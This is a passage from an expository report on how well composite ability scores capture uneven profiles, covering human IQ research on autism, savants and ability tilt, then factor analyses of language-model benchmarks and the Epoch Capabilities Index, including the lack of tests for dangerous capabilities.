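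De Jong (2023), in *The Validity of WISC-V Profiles of Strengths and Weaknesses*, simulated a million people taking the Dutch WISC-V to test what uneven profiles represent. Each simulated subtest score depended on g, a broad ability such as working memory, a narrower skill specific to that subtest, and error. When an index score was significantly above or below a person's overall performance, the broad ability it was meant to measure was also unusually high or low for that person in only 40% to 74% of cases. The other gaps came from the narrower skills, error or both. In the Dutch data, the narrower skills accounted for about 31% of the variance in a subtest and the broad abilities for only 15%. An apparent strength in working memory may therefore reflect only a talent for repeating digits.

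### Autistic people on two kinds of test

Autistic people are a good test of how a composite score treats uneven abilities, because their profiles differ from the norm in a fairly consistent way. *Cognitive Profile of Autism and Intellectual Disorder in Wechsler's Scales* (Ferreira, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combined 31 studies of autism and intellectual disability. Autistic people without an intellectual disability had an average full-scale IQ of 95, with averages of about 100 for perceptual reasoning and 88 for processing speed. Scores on individual subtests differ more. *Abstract Spatial Reasoning as an Autistic Strength* (Stevenson and Gernsbacher, 2013) found, across nearly 40 earlier studies, that autistic people scored two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on Block Design, which involves copying patterns with coloured blocks, than on the other subtests. Their lowest score was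 usually on Comprehension, which asks about everyday social situations.

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test of 60 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one missing. It requires no speech and little spoken instruction. Raven's correlates strongly with g, so most people do about equally well on it and on the Wechsler scales. Dawson and colleagues, in *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence* (2007), gave both tests to 38 autistic children, who scored on average 30 percentile points higher on Raven's. Non-autistic children showed no such gap, and the contrast was similar in adults. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, a third of the autistic children scored above the 90th percentile on Raven's, while none did on the Wechsler scale. One child scored at the 24th percentile on the Wechsler scale and the 94th on Raven's, roughly equivalent to IQs of 89 and 123.

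Later studies found the gap more often than not, but its size varied. Soulières, Dawson and colleagues (2011), in *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II*, tested people with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis for autistic people whose speech had developed on time. The average percentiles were:

| Group | Number of people | Wechsler full-scale | Raven's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asperger adults | 32 | 47th | 74th |
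| Non-autistic adults | 39 | 69th | 81st |
| Asperger children | 25 | 52nd | 59th |
| Non-autistic children | 27 | 69th | 72nd |

The gap was significantly larger for the Asperger adults than for the other adults, but it did not differ significantly between the two groups of children. Soulières and colleagues also describe two other studies. In one, by Bölte and colleagues, only autistic people with Wechsler IQs below 85 did relatively better on Raven's. The other, a large population-based study by Charman and colleagues, found higher Raven's scores among autistic children generally. A comparison of 37 autistic children with IQs above 70 found no significant gap. The advantage may therefore occur mainly in autistic people with low Wechsler scores.

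Raven's is not necessarily more accurate than the Wechsler scales. Giofrè et al. (2019), in *The intellectual profile of children with autism spectrum disorders may be underestimated*, warn that any single test is an unreliable measure of general intelligence. If autistic people have a particular strength in visual reasoning, Raven's could overrate their other abilities. Soulières and colleagues take the opposite view, partly because the Asperger participants' strengths were mainly verbal, yet the adults still did better on Raven's. Ferreira and colleagues note that full-scale IQ is more closely related to everyday functioning in people with conditions such as autism than in other people. A Wechsler score can therefore underrate an autistic person's reasoning and still be a useful guide to how much help they will need in daily life. A difference in average scores cannot show whether a test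 measures the same thing in both groups, a property called measurement invariance.

### Savant skills

A savant is someone with an outstanding skill far above their general ability, most often in music, art, arithmetic, memory or working out the weekday of a given date. This is an extreme spike, in the terms used for composite scores. One of the best-studied cases is Christopher, whom Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli described in *The Mind of a Savant* (1995). He could not look after himself and scored far below average on nonverbal intelligence tests, but he could read, write or converse in more than 15 languages.

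Nobody knows how common such skills are. In 1978 Bernard Rimland reported special abilities in 531 of 5,400 autistic children, or about 10%, based on questionnaires that parents had filled in. Many later writers repeated the figure. In 1977 A. Lewis Hill had surveyed American institutions for people with intellectual disabilities and arrived at about 0.06%. The two surveys covered different populations and relied on different observers. Overworked staff may never find out that a resident can name the weekday of any date, while parents may overrate their children's abilities. The families who returned Rimland's questionnaires were also not a random sample.

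In a 2009 study of 137 autistic people, Howlin, Goode, Hutton and Rutter used a stricter definition. A skill that parents reported had to be above the population norm as well as the person's own level. They also counted Wechsler subtest scores at least one standard deviation above the norm and two above the person's own average. At least one of these standards was met by 28.5% of participants, a higher rate than Rimland's partly because a high subtest score counted even if it had never led to a visible talent. None of the participants with a nonverbal IQ below 50 had a savant skill, which suggests that general ability still affects who develops one, although you can't tell from an IQ in the 70s whether someone has learned 15 languages.

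### Weaker correlations among abler people

Uneven abilities may also be more common among people with high overall scores. In 1989 Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel divided the norm samples of the Wechsler tests for children and adults into five ability groups. The average correlation between subtests fell from about 0.7 among people with IQs below 78 to about 0.4 among those above 122. With 11 subtests, the first component would then account for 73% of the variance in the lowest group and 45% in the highest. Spearman noticed this pattern in 1927, and psychologists now call it Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

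This is a stronger claim than range restriction because it means general ability influences separate abilities less as people become more able. If so, a composite could differ in how well it predicts each skill in two groups, even if both have the same spread of general ability.

In 2009, Elliot Tucker-Drob found strong evidence that abilities are less correlated among people with higher general ability. Using a nationally representative American sample, he let each ability's loading on the general factor change gradually with general ability, rather than dividing people into groups. The general factor accounted for about 75% of the variation in seven abilities among adults with very low scores and about 30% among those with very high scores. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Blum and Holling estimated that the average correlation between tests falls by about 0.15 when a sample's average IQ is 30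 points higher, which is close to the rate in Detterman and Daniel's data.

In 2007, however, Arden and Plomin found only scant evidence of the effect in middle childhood. Murray, Dixon and Johnson objected in 2013 that lopsided score distributions can produce the pattern on their own. If a test is too easy for able people, most of them score near the maximum, and their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. The decline appears in many datasets, but how much of it comes from the people and how much from the tests is unsettled.

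### Ability tilt and the field of achievement

Ability tilt is the difference between a person's scores in two areas, usually mathematics and language. On the SAT, an American college admissions test, a student who scores 700 in mathematics and 500 in verbal has the same total as one who scores 500 in mathematics and 700 in verbal, but the opposite tilt.

In a 2007 study, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow examined what tilt predicts. They followed 2,409 people who had taken the SAT by age 13 and scored in the top 1% for their age. Over more than 25 years, they recorded achievements such as patents, novels and university posts. People with higher total scores were more likely to have such achievements. Tilt predicted the field of achievement. People with a mathematical tilt were more likely to have patents and posts in science and engineering, while those with a verbal tilt were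 more likely to have novels and posts in the humanities.

Thomas Coyle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2014 among about 1,950 young Americans who had not been chosen for exceptional ability. Students with a mathematical tilt more often studied science and technology, and students with a verbal tilt more often studied the humanities, even though tilt was largely unrelated to g. Because tilt is a difference score, it has the reliability problem described above. A small tilt is therefore poor evidence about any one student, but much of the error averages out across hundreds or thousands of people. Neither study shows that tilt alone causes the choice of field, since an early interest in mathematics could produce both the high score and the later career.

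Even two scores can leave out an ability that helps predict the outcome. In 2013 Harrison Kell, Lubinski, Benbow and James Steiger went back to 563 of the gifted adolescents, who had also taken tests of spatial ability. The SAT scores accounted for 10.8% of the variance between people with different kinds of creative achievement, and spatial ability accounted for another 7.6%. A composite can therefore predict broad outcomes such as school results well, even for people with uneven profiles, but predict poorly who will excel at a particular skill, which has to be tested directly.

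## Factor analyses of language model benchmarks

Since 2023, researchers have applied the psychologists' methods to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Most of these studies find one dimension that accounts for most of the differences in scores. They disagree about how many smaller dimensions there are, and about whether the large one is an ability or mainly a sign that some models are bigger and newer than others.

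### From a table of scores to a number of factors

A factor analysis starts from a table with one row for each AI model and one column for each test. The researcher standardises the columns and calculates the correlation between every pair. With 19 tests there are 171 correlations, too many to interpret one by one, so the researcher then looks for a few dimensions that would reproduce them.

The first component in a principal component analysis is the same measure that psychologists use for human test batteries. Each later component is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. A component's eigenvalue is its variance, in units of the variance of one standardised test. When Krakauer analysed five benchmarks, the first component had an eigenvalue of 4.50, which is 90% of the total of five, and the second had an eigenvalue of only 0.35.

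A principal component includes some of the variance unique to each test, which a factor leaves out. The first component therefore accounts for more of the variance than a single factor does, especially when there are few tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, a single factor accounts for 50% of the variance regardless of the number of tests, while the first component accounts for 54% with 12 tests and 63% with four. With four tests, the first component accounts for at least 25% even if the tests have nothing in common.

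Some component always comes out largest, even in random data, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. An old rule keeps any component that explains more variance than a single test, but it often keeps too many. Parallel analysis is stricter. The researcher shuffles the scores within each column, which destroys any real correlation between tests, then reruns the analysis, and does this thousands of times. A component is kept only if it is bigger than the matching component in, say, 95% of the shuffled tables. Krakauer's five benchmarks had complete scores for 19 AI models. In the shuffled tables, the first component exceeded 2.06 only 5% of the time. The real first component was well above that threshold, but the second was below its threshold of 1.48.

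### One factor or several

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study, analysed published results for 29 AI models on 27 tasks. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56. A method that balances fit against simplicity suggested three factors, which Burnell and colleagues interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance.

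The evidence for exactly three factors is weak. On a common index of fit that runs from 0 to 1, the study's statistical model scored 0.70, while researchers usually want at least 0.90. The factors also correlated with one another (0.51, 0.43 and 0.22), as Thurstone's separate abilities did. A higher general factor with loadings of about 1.0 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling would reproduce all three correlations. The study is therefore compatible with a general factor, but it doesn't prove that one exists, because three loadings can usually fit three correlations.

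Burnell and colleagues also found that AI models tuned to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). Tuning may not have caused all of this, since tuned and untuned models differ in other ways. Still, it is an early sign that a training choice can raise one ability while another falls.

Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. In March 2024 they collected 3,862 entries from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, knowledge of particular subjects, and reading and writing. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher decides beforehand which tests belong to which factor and then checks whether the data fit.

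Kearns reports that the data fit a general factor and a smaller factor combining subject knowledge with reading and writing, rather than the four human abilities. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 66% of the variance. The number of parameters accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the general factor, with diminishing returns as AI models grew.

Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" to avoid calling it intelligence. Gignac had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to complete novel tasks, and had suggested that language models may instead show achievement, like a pupil who has studied the subject. Krakauer summarises Ilić and Gignac's paper as concluding that the models show achievement, though its abstract leaves the question open. If AI models do well on many tests because they were trained on a lot of material in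 every subject, their general score will be a poor guide to their ability in any subject that a developer deliberately adds to the training material or leaves out.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to forecast the scores of future AI models from those of existing ones. They analysed the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a series that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores and was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97% of the variance.

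Ruan and colleagues used the smaller components to forecast how well AI models would work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Using data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance, and they concluded that programming ability drove success. A component can therefore matter a lot for a particular kind of task even if it accounts for little of the variation in ordinary benchmark scores.

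### Size and release date as causes

If two skills both improve as AI models get bigger, they will correlate even if they have nothing else in common:

**correlation due to size = √(share of variance in skill 1 due to size × share in skill 2)**

If model size accounts for half the variance in each skill, size alone produces a correlation of 0.5 between skills. People have no close equivalent to model size, which developers can increase and expect better scores in both law and arithmetic.

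Kearns measured the effect of model size in 4,395 AI models on a public leaderboard, using 19 short reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The number of parameters accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. When Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict, the mean correlation fell to 0.48, which is about the same as the average correlation between human ability tests. A few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

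Kearns goes further and concludes that the dominant factor in such studies is illusory and stands for the size of the language model. The main evidence is that the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared in an ordinary factor analysis, but 41% in Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes size. But that statistical model also replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because scores on multiple-choice questions level off near the rate of guessing and again near 100%. When Kearns made only that change, the largest factor again accounted for 41%. The drop therefore seems to come from the curve, and adding size made almost no further difference.

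Another of Kearns's experiments suggests that the factor is more than size. Kearns set one task aside, estimated each AI model's abilities from the other 18, and used the results of the weakest 80% of AI models on the missing task to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. Size alone gave worse predictions than the other tasks did for all 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 3.6 compared with 1.2 for Kearns's method. If the other tasks measured only size, they could not have predicted scores so much better than size itself.

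In the same experiment, a general score was least reliable where the strongest AI models had become good at a task and the weaker models' results gave little reason to expect it. On "web of lies", which asks who is telling the truth in a chain of accusations, the error was ten times larger for the strongest models than for the rest.

Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale, because a small model can learn from an enormous amount of text. Ruan and colleagues estimated training compute, the total calculation used in training, as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which accounted for more than 90% of its variance. Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same compute.

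Release date has a similar effect. In Krakauer's data, it accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 72% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). By the formula above, date alone would make these two benchmarks correlate at 0.58. Krakauer removed the trend by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each AI model's distance from the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but it was still the only component to pass parallel analysis. AI models that scored above the line in mathematics usually scored above it in science too.

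Size and date therefore cause part of the general factor, but not all of it. A composite can still be useful even if it measures scale, because a developer who trains a much bigger AI model should expect gains in most fields, perhaps including dangerous ones. The composite becomes a weaker guide when developers stop competing mainly on scale and start training for particular skills.

### Related entries and skills specific to one benchmark

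Many entries on public leaderboards are slightly retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few original AI models, a problem that human samples rarely have. Counting them all as independent makes results look more precise than they are and gives popular model families too much influence. It probably does not create the general factor, though. Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis with 1,599 and 2,415 entries, removing fewer near-copies each time, and got very similar results.

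Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, allowed for these relationships when they analysed more than 4,000 entries on the leaderboard that Kearns used. The person or organisation that submitted an entry accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, twice as much as the model's basic design. The submitter's identity is a proxy for many things that the leaderboard does not record, including training data and methods.

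They also compared six possible structures for the relationships between individual questions in six benchmarks. The structure they chose is called a bifactor model, a statistical model in which every answer depends on two separate abilities:

**answer to a question = general loading × general factor + specific loading × benchmark factor + residual**

The benchmark factor covers whatever the questions in one benchmark have in common beyond what the general factor explains. It is uncorrelated with the general factor and with the other benchmark factors. In a hierarchy like Carroll's, by contrast, the general factor affects an answer only through the narrower abilities below it.

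Hardy and colleagues tested how well each structure predicted answers they had left out of the analysis. The first score below is the chance that the statistical model gives a correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The second is the average error in the predicted probability.

| Structure | Chance of ranking answers correctly | Average error |
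|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor only | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Hierarchy | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The bifactor structure predicted individual answers slightly better than unrelated factors did. Unrelated factors fitted the correlations worst because they allow none between benchmarks. The most flexible structure, in the last row, fitted the existing correlations best but predicted new answers badly, a typical sign that a statistical model has fitted chance patterns in the data.

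The names of benchmarks were also a poor guide to what their questions had in common. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Under all six structures, some pairs of questions remained more closely related than the structure could account for. A benchmark described as testing "reasoning" may not measure a single skill, and it may partly measure the same thing as tests of something else.

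The general factor rose strongly and consistently with the number of parameters. Most benchmark-specific factors barely changed with size, except the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Training methods affected some of the others more than size did. Instruction tuning greatly raised the factor for IFEval, which tests instruction following. It also seemed to lower the factor for MuSR, which Hardy and colleagues describe as a test of "soft reasoning", but that estimate was much less stable. The IFEval result is a clear case of targeted training improving one skill well beyond what the general factor predicts.

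Their correction also changed the order of the AI models, mostly at the top. The rank correlation between the original leaderboard and the estimated general factor was 0.86, but of the roughly 40 AI models in the top 1% of over 4,000 entries, only one stayed there. A composite score can rank a large group of AI models fairly well and still be unreliable about which are the very best, and a regulator would most want to identify those.

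### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer claims that AI models are becoming more specialised and that the general factor peaked in early 2024. The evidence comes from four benchmarks: MMLU (knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). Krakauer divided the AI models into periods according to how developers were building them:

| Period | AI models | First component |
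|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

On this account, developers at first all took the same approach, training bigger AI models on more text. Some then began to build models that reason at length before answering, or to train models specifically for code.

The figure of 64% is almost no evidence of a decline, because it comes from only four AI models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the previous period, the first component reached 64% in one shuffle out of 20. With four models, it would typically account for around 60% of the variance even if the four tests were completely unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis can't be applied to so small a table, and treats the result for this period as a description that more data would have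 to confirm.

The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is better supported but still depends on 15 AI models. Krakauer argues that it must come from real differences in design, because a period of a few months is too short for much of a time trend. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and included the weakest of the AI models with complete scores. On the five-benchmark version of the data, the average score rose from 59% in that period to 80% in the next. The later AI models were probably closer together in general ability and closer to the maximum score on some tests, and either would lower the correlations even if the models had not become more specialised. Psychologists have raised the same objection to the weaker correlations among abler people.

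When Krakauer added AI models one at a time in order of release, the share of variance explained by the first component never fell below 90% and ended at 93%. Krakauer reasonably argues that older models dominate this pooled analysis and hide a recent change. A formal test found a turning point in early 2024, but the test is hard to trust because each step in the series reuses nearly all the data from the step before.

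*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* provides a better check because its sample is larger and more recent. It covers 156 AI models and ten harder benchmarks, including several that test agents or long reasoning. If the general factor had broken up, a second factor should have appeared in these results. Parallel analysis found only the general factor already described, which explained 75% of the variance. That factor was most closely related to GPQA Diamond and least to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects.

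The 75% isn't directly comparable with Krakauer's 92%, because the 75% is for a factor from ten tests and the 92% is for a first component from four. If four tests all correlated with each other at 0.75, their first component would explain 81% of the variance, almost the same as Krakauer's figure for mid-2024. Together, the two studies are consistent with a modest decline since 2023 and don't support a collapse. They can't rule out a split among the few leading AI models, because the sample of 156 mixes strong and weak models and the analysis did not remove the effects of size or date.

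Krakauer also reports that abilities trade off against one another once the general factor is removed, but this result is mostly arithmetic. After the first component was subtracted from the five benchmarks, the ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, and seven of them were negative. The first component gave all five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so each AI model's five remainders must add up to about zero. If one is high, the others have to be low on average. Five remainders that add up to zero and have equal variance always have an average correlation of exactly −1/4, whatever the AI models' abilities. The departures from that average are more informative. The remainders for MATH and GPQA Diamond had a correlation of 0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval had one of 0.53, so there may be a real difference between difficult reasoning, which the first pair tests, and routine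 execution, which the second pair tests.

### Why the results differ

| Study | AI models | Tests | Largest factor or component | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor, 33% | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor, 66% | 2 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Component, nearly 80% | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor, 72% of shared variance | 5 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Component, 90% | 1 |
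| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor, 75% | 1 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, redrawing them so that each fits a distinct cluster of tasks. Rotation spreads the general variance across all three factors, so their 33% is not comparable with the other figures. If all 27 of their tasks had correlated at the average of 0.56, an unrotated first component would have accounted for about 58% of the variance. Kearns's 72% is not directly comparable either, because it excludes the variance unique to each task.

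The choice of AI models also has a large effect. Krakauer's models date from 2023 on and range from fairly weak chatbots to some of the first reasoning systems, and this spread raises correlations. Only 19 of the 39 models in the full table had complete scores, because developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once all models do well on it. The missing scores could hide differences among the strongest models, although a saturated benchmark would not have detected those differences anyway.

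The choice of tests matters at least as much. Scores on five well-known benchmarks that every large developer tries to do well on are likely to correlate. Among Kearns's 19 narrow tasks, rank correlations ranged from 0.11, between sports knowledge and "web of lies", to 0.93, between two tasks about recalling the properties of listed objects. Adding a single benchmark can change the result. When Krakauer included MMLU-Pro, only nine AI models had all six scores, and the first component accounted for 62% of the variance. Across all the AI models with both scores, MMLU-Pro had almost no correlation with HumanEval.

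*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* contains an even clearer example, though from only ten AI models. People's scores on Raven's puzzles correlate strongly with g, but the models' scores on similar puzzles, shown as images, correlated at only 0.09 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. A battery with several such puzzles might well have produced a second factor that the ten benchmarks in the main analysis could not have revealed.

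### Almost no tests of dangerous abilities

None of these batteries was designed to measure dangerous capabilities. They mostly test school and university knowledge, mathematics, programming, common sense and following instructions. Burnell and colleagues included tests of bias and of recognising abusive comments, but these do not measure whether an AI model could help someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen. Kearns states that the BIG-Bench Hard tasks do not assess safety.

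Of the ten benchmarks given to the 156 AI models, the closest to a hacking test is Terminal-Bench, which sets practical tasks on a computer's command line. Its loading on the general factor was 0.83. If a hacking test had the same loading, an AI model with average general ability would have about a 4% chance of crossing a danger threshold one standard deviation above the mean. That is between the 1% and 8% calculated earlier for correlations of 0.9 and 0.7. However, the analysis did not include a hacking test, so it cannot show what loading one would have.

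Adding one hacking test to a set of benchmarks would not be enough to show whether hacking is a separate ability, because factor analysis identifies variation that several tests share. Suppose ten ordinary benchmarks each have a loading of 0.85 on the general factor, and a single hacking test has a loading of 0.3. The general factor then accounts for only 9% of the variance in hacking scores. Yet the first component of all 11 tests accounts for 69% of the total variance, and the second has an eigenvalue of 0.9, too small to keep. The researcher would report one strong general factor, and most of the variation in hacking scores would be left in the residual of one test.

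If two similar hacking tests were added, and all three correlated with one another at 0.73, the second component's eigenvalue would rise to 2.1 and pass parallel analysis in any large sample. This would happen even though the AI models and the ten ordinary benchmarks were unchanged. Whether a study finds one general factor in language models therefore depends on how many tests of each skill it includes, and studies so far have included almost no tests of the skills that could do the most harm.

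## Epoch's Capabilities Index and what it leaves out

Factor analysis works best on a nearly complete table of scores, but developers rarely run their AI models on all the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works despite these gaps and can rank models released years apart. Epoch AI publishes the method and the scores, so anyone can check how far a model's ability in a particular skill differs from what its overall score would suggest.

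### How the index works

The ECI gives each AI model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI compares this to the Elo ratings used in chess, which can rate puzzles as well as players. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* links the numbers with an S-shaped curve called a logistic function:

**predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))**

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s is the benchmark's slope and e is about 2.718. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. A benchmark with a steep slope goes from too hard to too easy over a short range of capability, as happens if its questions are all about equally difficult.

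Suppose a mathematics benchmark has a difficulty of 138 and a slope of 0.25. An AI model with a capability of 142 is 4 points above the difficulty, and 4 × 0.25 is 1, so its predicted score is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The predicted score is 50% for a model at 138, 95% at 150 and 98% at 154. Four points of capability therefore add 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve but only about 3 near the top, where scores on the benchmark barely differ between a strong AI model and a much stronger one.

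The paper's data covered 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about one in five. The method links these results through models that took more than one benchmark. If an old model took only an easy benchmark and a new one took only a hard benchmark, the models that took both show how much harder the second benchmark is. The method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values to discourage extreme estimates. The data excluded models with three or fewer scores, and the ECI still requires at least four.

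The results can't determine where the scale starts or how big one point is. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes both the starting point and the point size by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores, and the scale has no maximum.

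On 23 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the highest score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had 166. Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Among models without such reasoning, the leading score rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. At 14 points a year, the three-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and the leaders represents less than three months of progress.

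Gaps of that size are also within the margin of error. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8), and the intervals of the next three AI models all included 162.5. The interval for Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, ran from 140.5 to 157.8, so the index could hardly show whether it was well behind or far ahead of the leaders of its time.

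### How well one number fits

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the paper reports an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores. R² is the share of the variance in actual scores that the predictions account for, and 0.81 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average was 0.71, a correlation of about 0.84. If a hacking test fitted the index equally well, an average AI model would have a 1% to 3% chance of crossing a danger threshold one standard deviation above the mean. These figures make the index look somewhat more predictive than it is, because each score helped set the numbers used to predict it.

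A fairer test is whether the index predicts a measure it doesn't include. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The paper fitted a line between index scores and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. The index therefore predicts general performance better than most of its component benchmarks do, although index scores and time horizons both rise with release date, which helps any forecast across several years.

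Some of the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. According to the paper, this is weak evidence that Anthropic's training emphasizes code more and Google DeepMind's emphasizes images more.

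Individual AI models can be a long way from the curve. An earlier set of Epoch AI's data includes models with almost the same ECI but very different scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, or on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

| Benchmark | AI model | ECI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 138.57 | 73% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | o3-mini | 138.58 | 64% |
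| OTIS Mock AIME | Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.59 | 40% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 113.60 | 84% |
| GSM8K | Falcon-180B | 114.00 | 54% |

Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a model trained mainly for programming, beat a general model about 25 times its size by 30 percentage points. Without any new training, allowing the same Claude model about 27,000 tokens for reasoning raised its score by 29 percentage points, to 69%, but raised its ECI by only two points, to 140.63. The 90% band around each curve in Epoch AI's charts covers uncertainty about the average score at a given ECI, so individual models may fall outside it.

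Direct comparisons of benchmarks also show a strong general dimension. The median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. If every pair had exactly these correlations, a general factor could account for 68% of the variance in each benchmark and its category for another 11%. The remaining 21% would be error or skill specific to that benchmark.

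Some pairs of benchmarks had only five AI models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time by chance, though a median over more than a hundred pairs is less affected by chance. Epoch AI's caution about wide time spans also applies here. METR's time horizons cover AI models from 2019 to 2025, while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. The figure of 0.68 therefore probably overstates how well one skill predicts another among current competing models.

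### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and AI models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. The most heavily weighted benchmarks all had positive and fairly similar weights, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very advanced mathematics, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond.

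The first component explained half the variance, much less than the 75% to 90% in several other studies, which used fewer tests. If there were 30 tests, a first component of that size would imply an average correlation of about 0.48 between them, close to the figure for human ability tests. Many of the scores were also estimates. Where an AI model had no score on a benchmark, Epoch AI used a weighted average of the five most similar models' scores. This makes the analysis possible but assumes that the model is not unusually good at the missing test.

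The second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to tests of AI models acting as agents, such as doing office work, operating a computer or running a factory in a video game, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. A colleague immediately recognised the profile as Claude's, and Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The five AI models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

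Successive versions of Claude share much of their training, so those five count for less than five independent cases. But the contrast between the two companies has lasted. Epoch AI now calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as the general index, so a model with a mathematics score of 170 did as well on the mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 170. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but led in software engineering with 167. GPT-6 Astra's six-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress at the recent rate, so in these fields, at least, the unevenness of the leading models amounts to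 only months of progress.

### One deep ability or many separate ones

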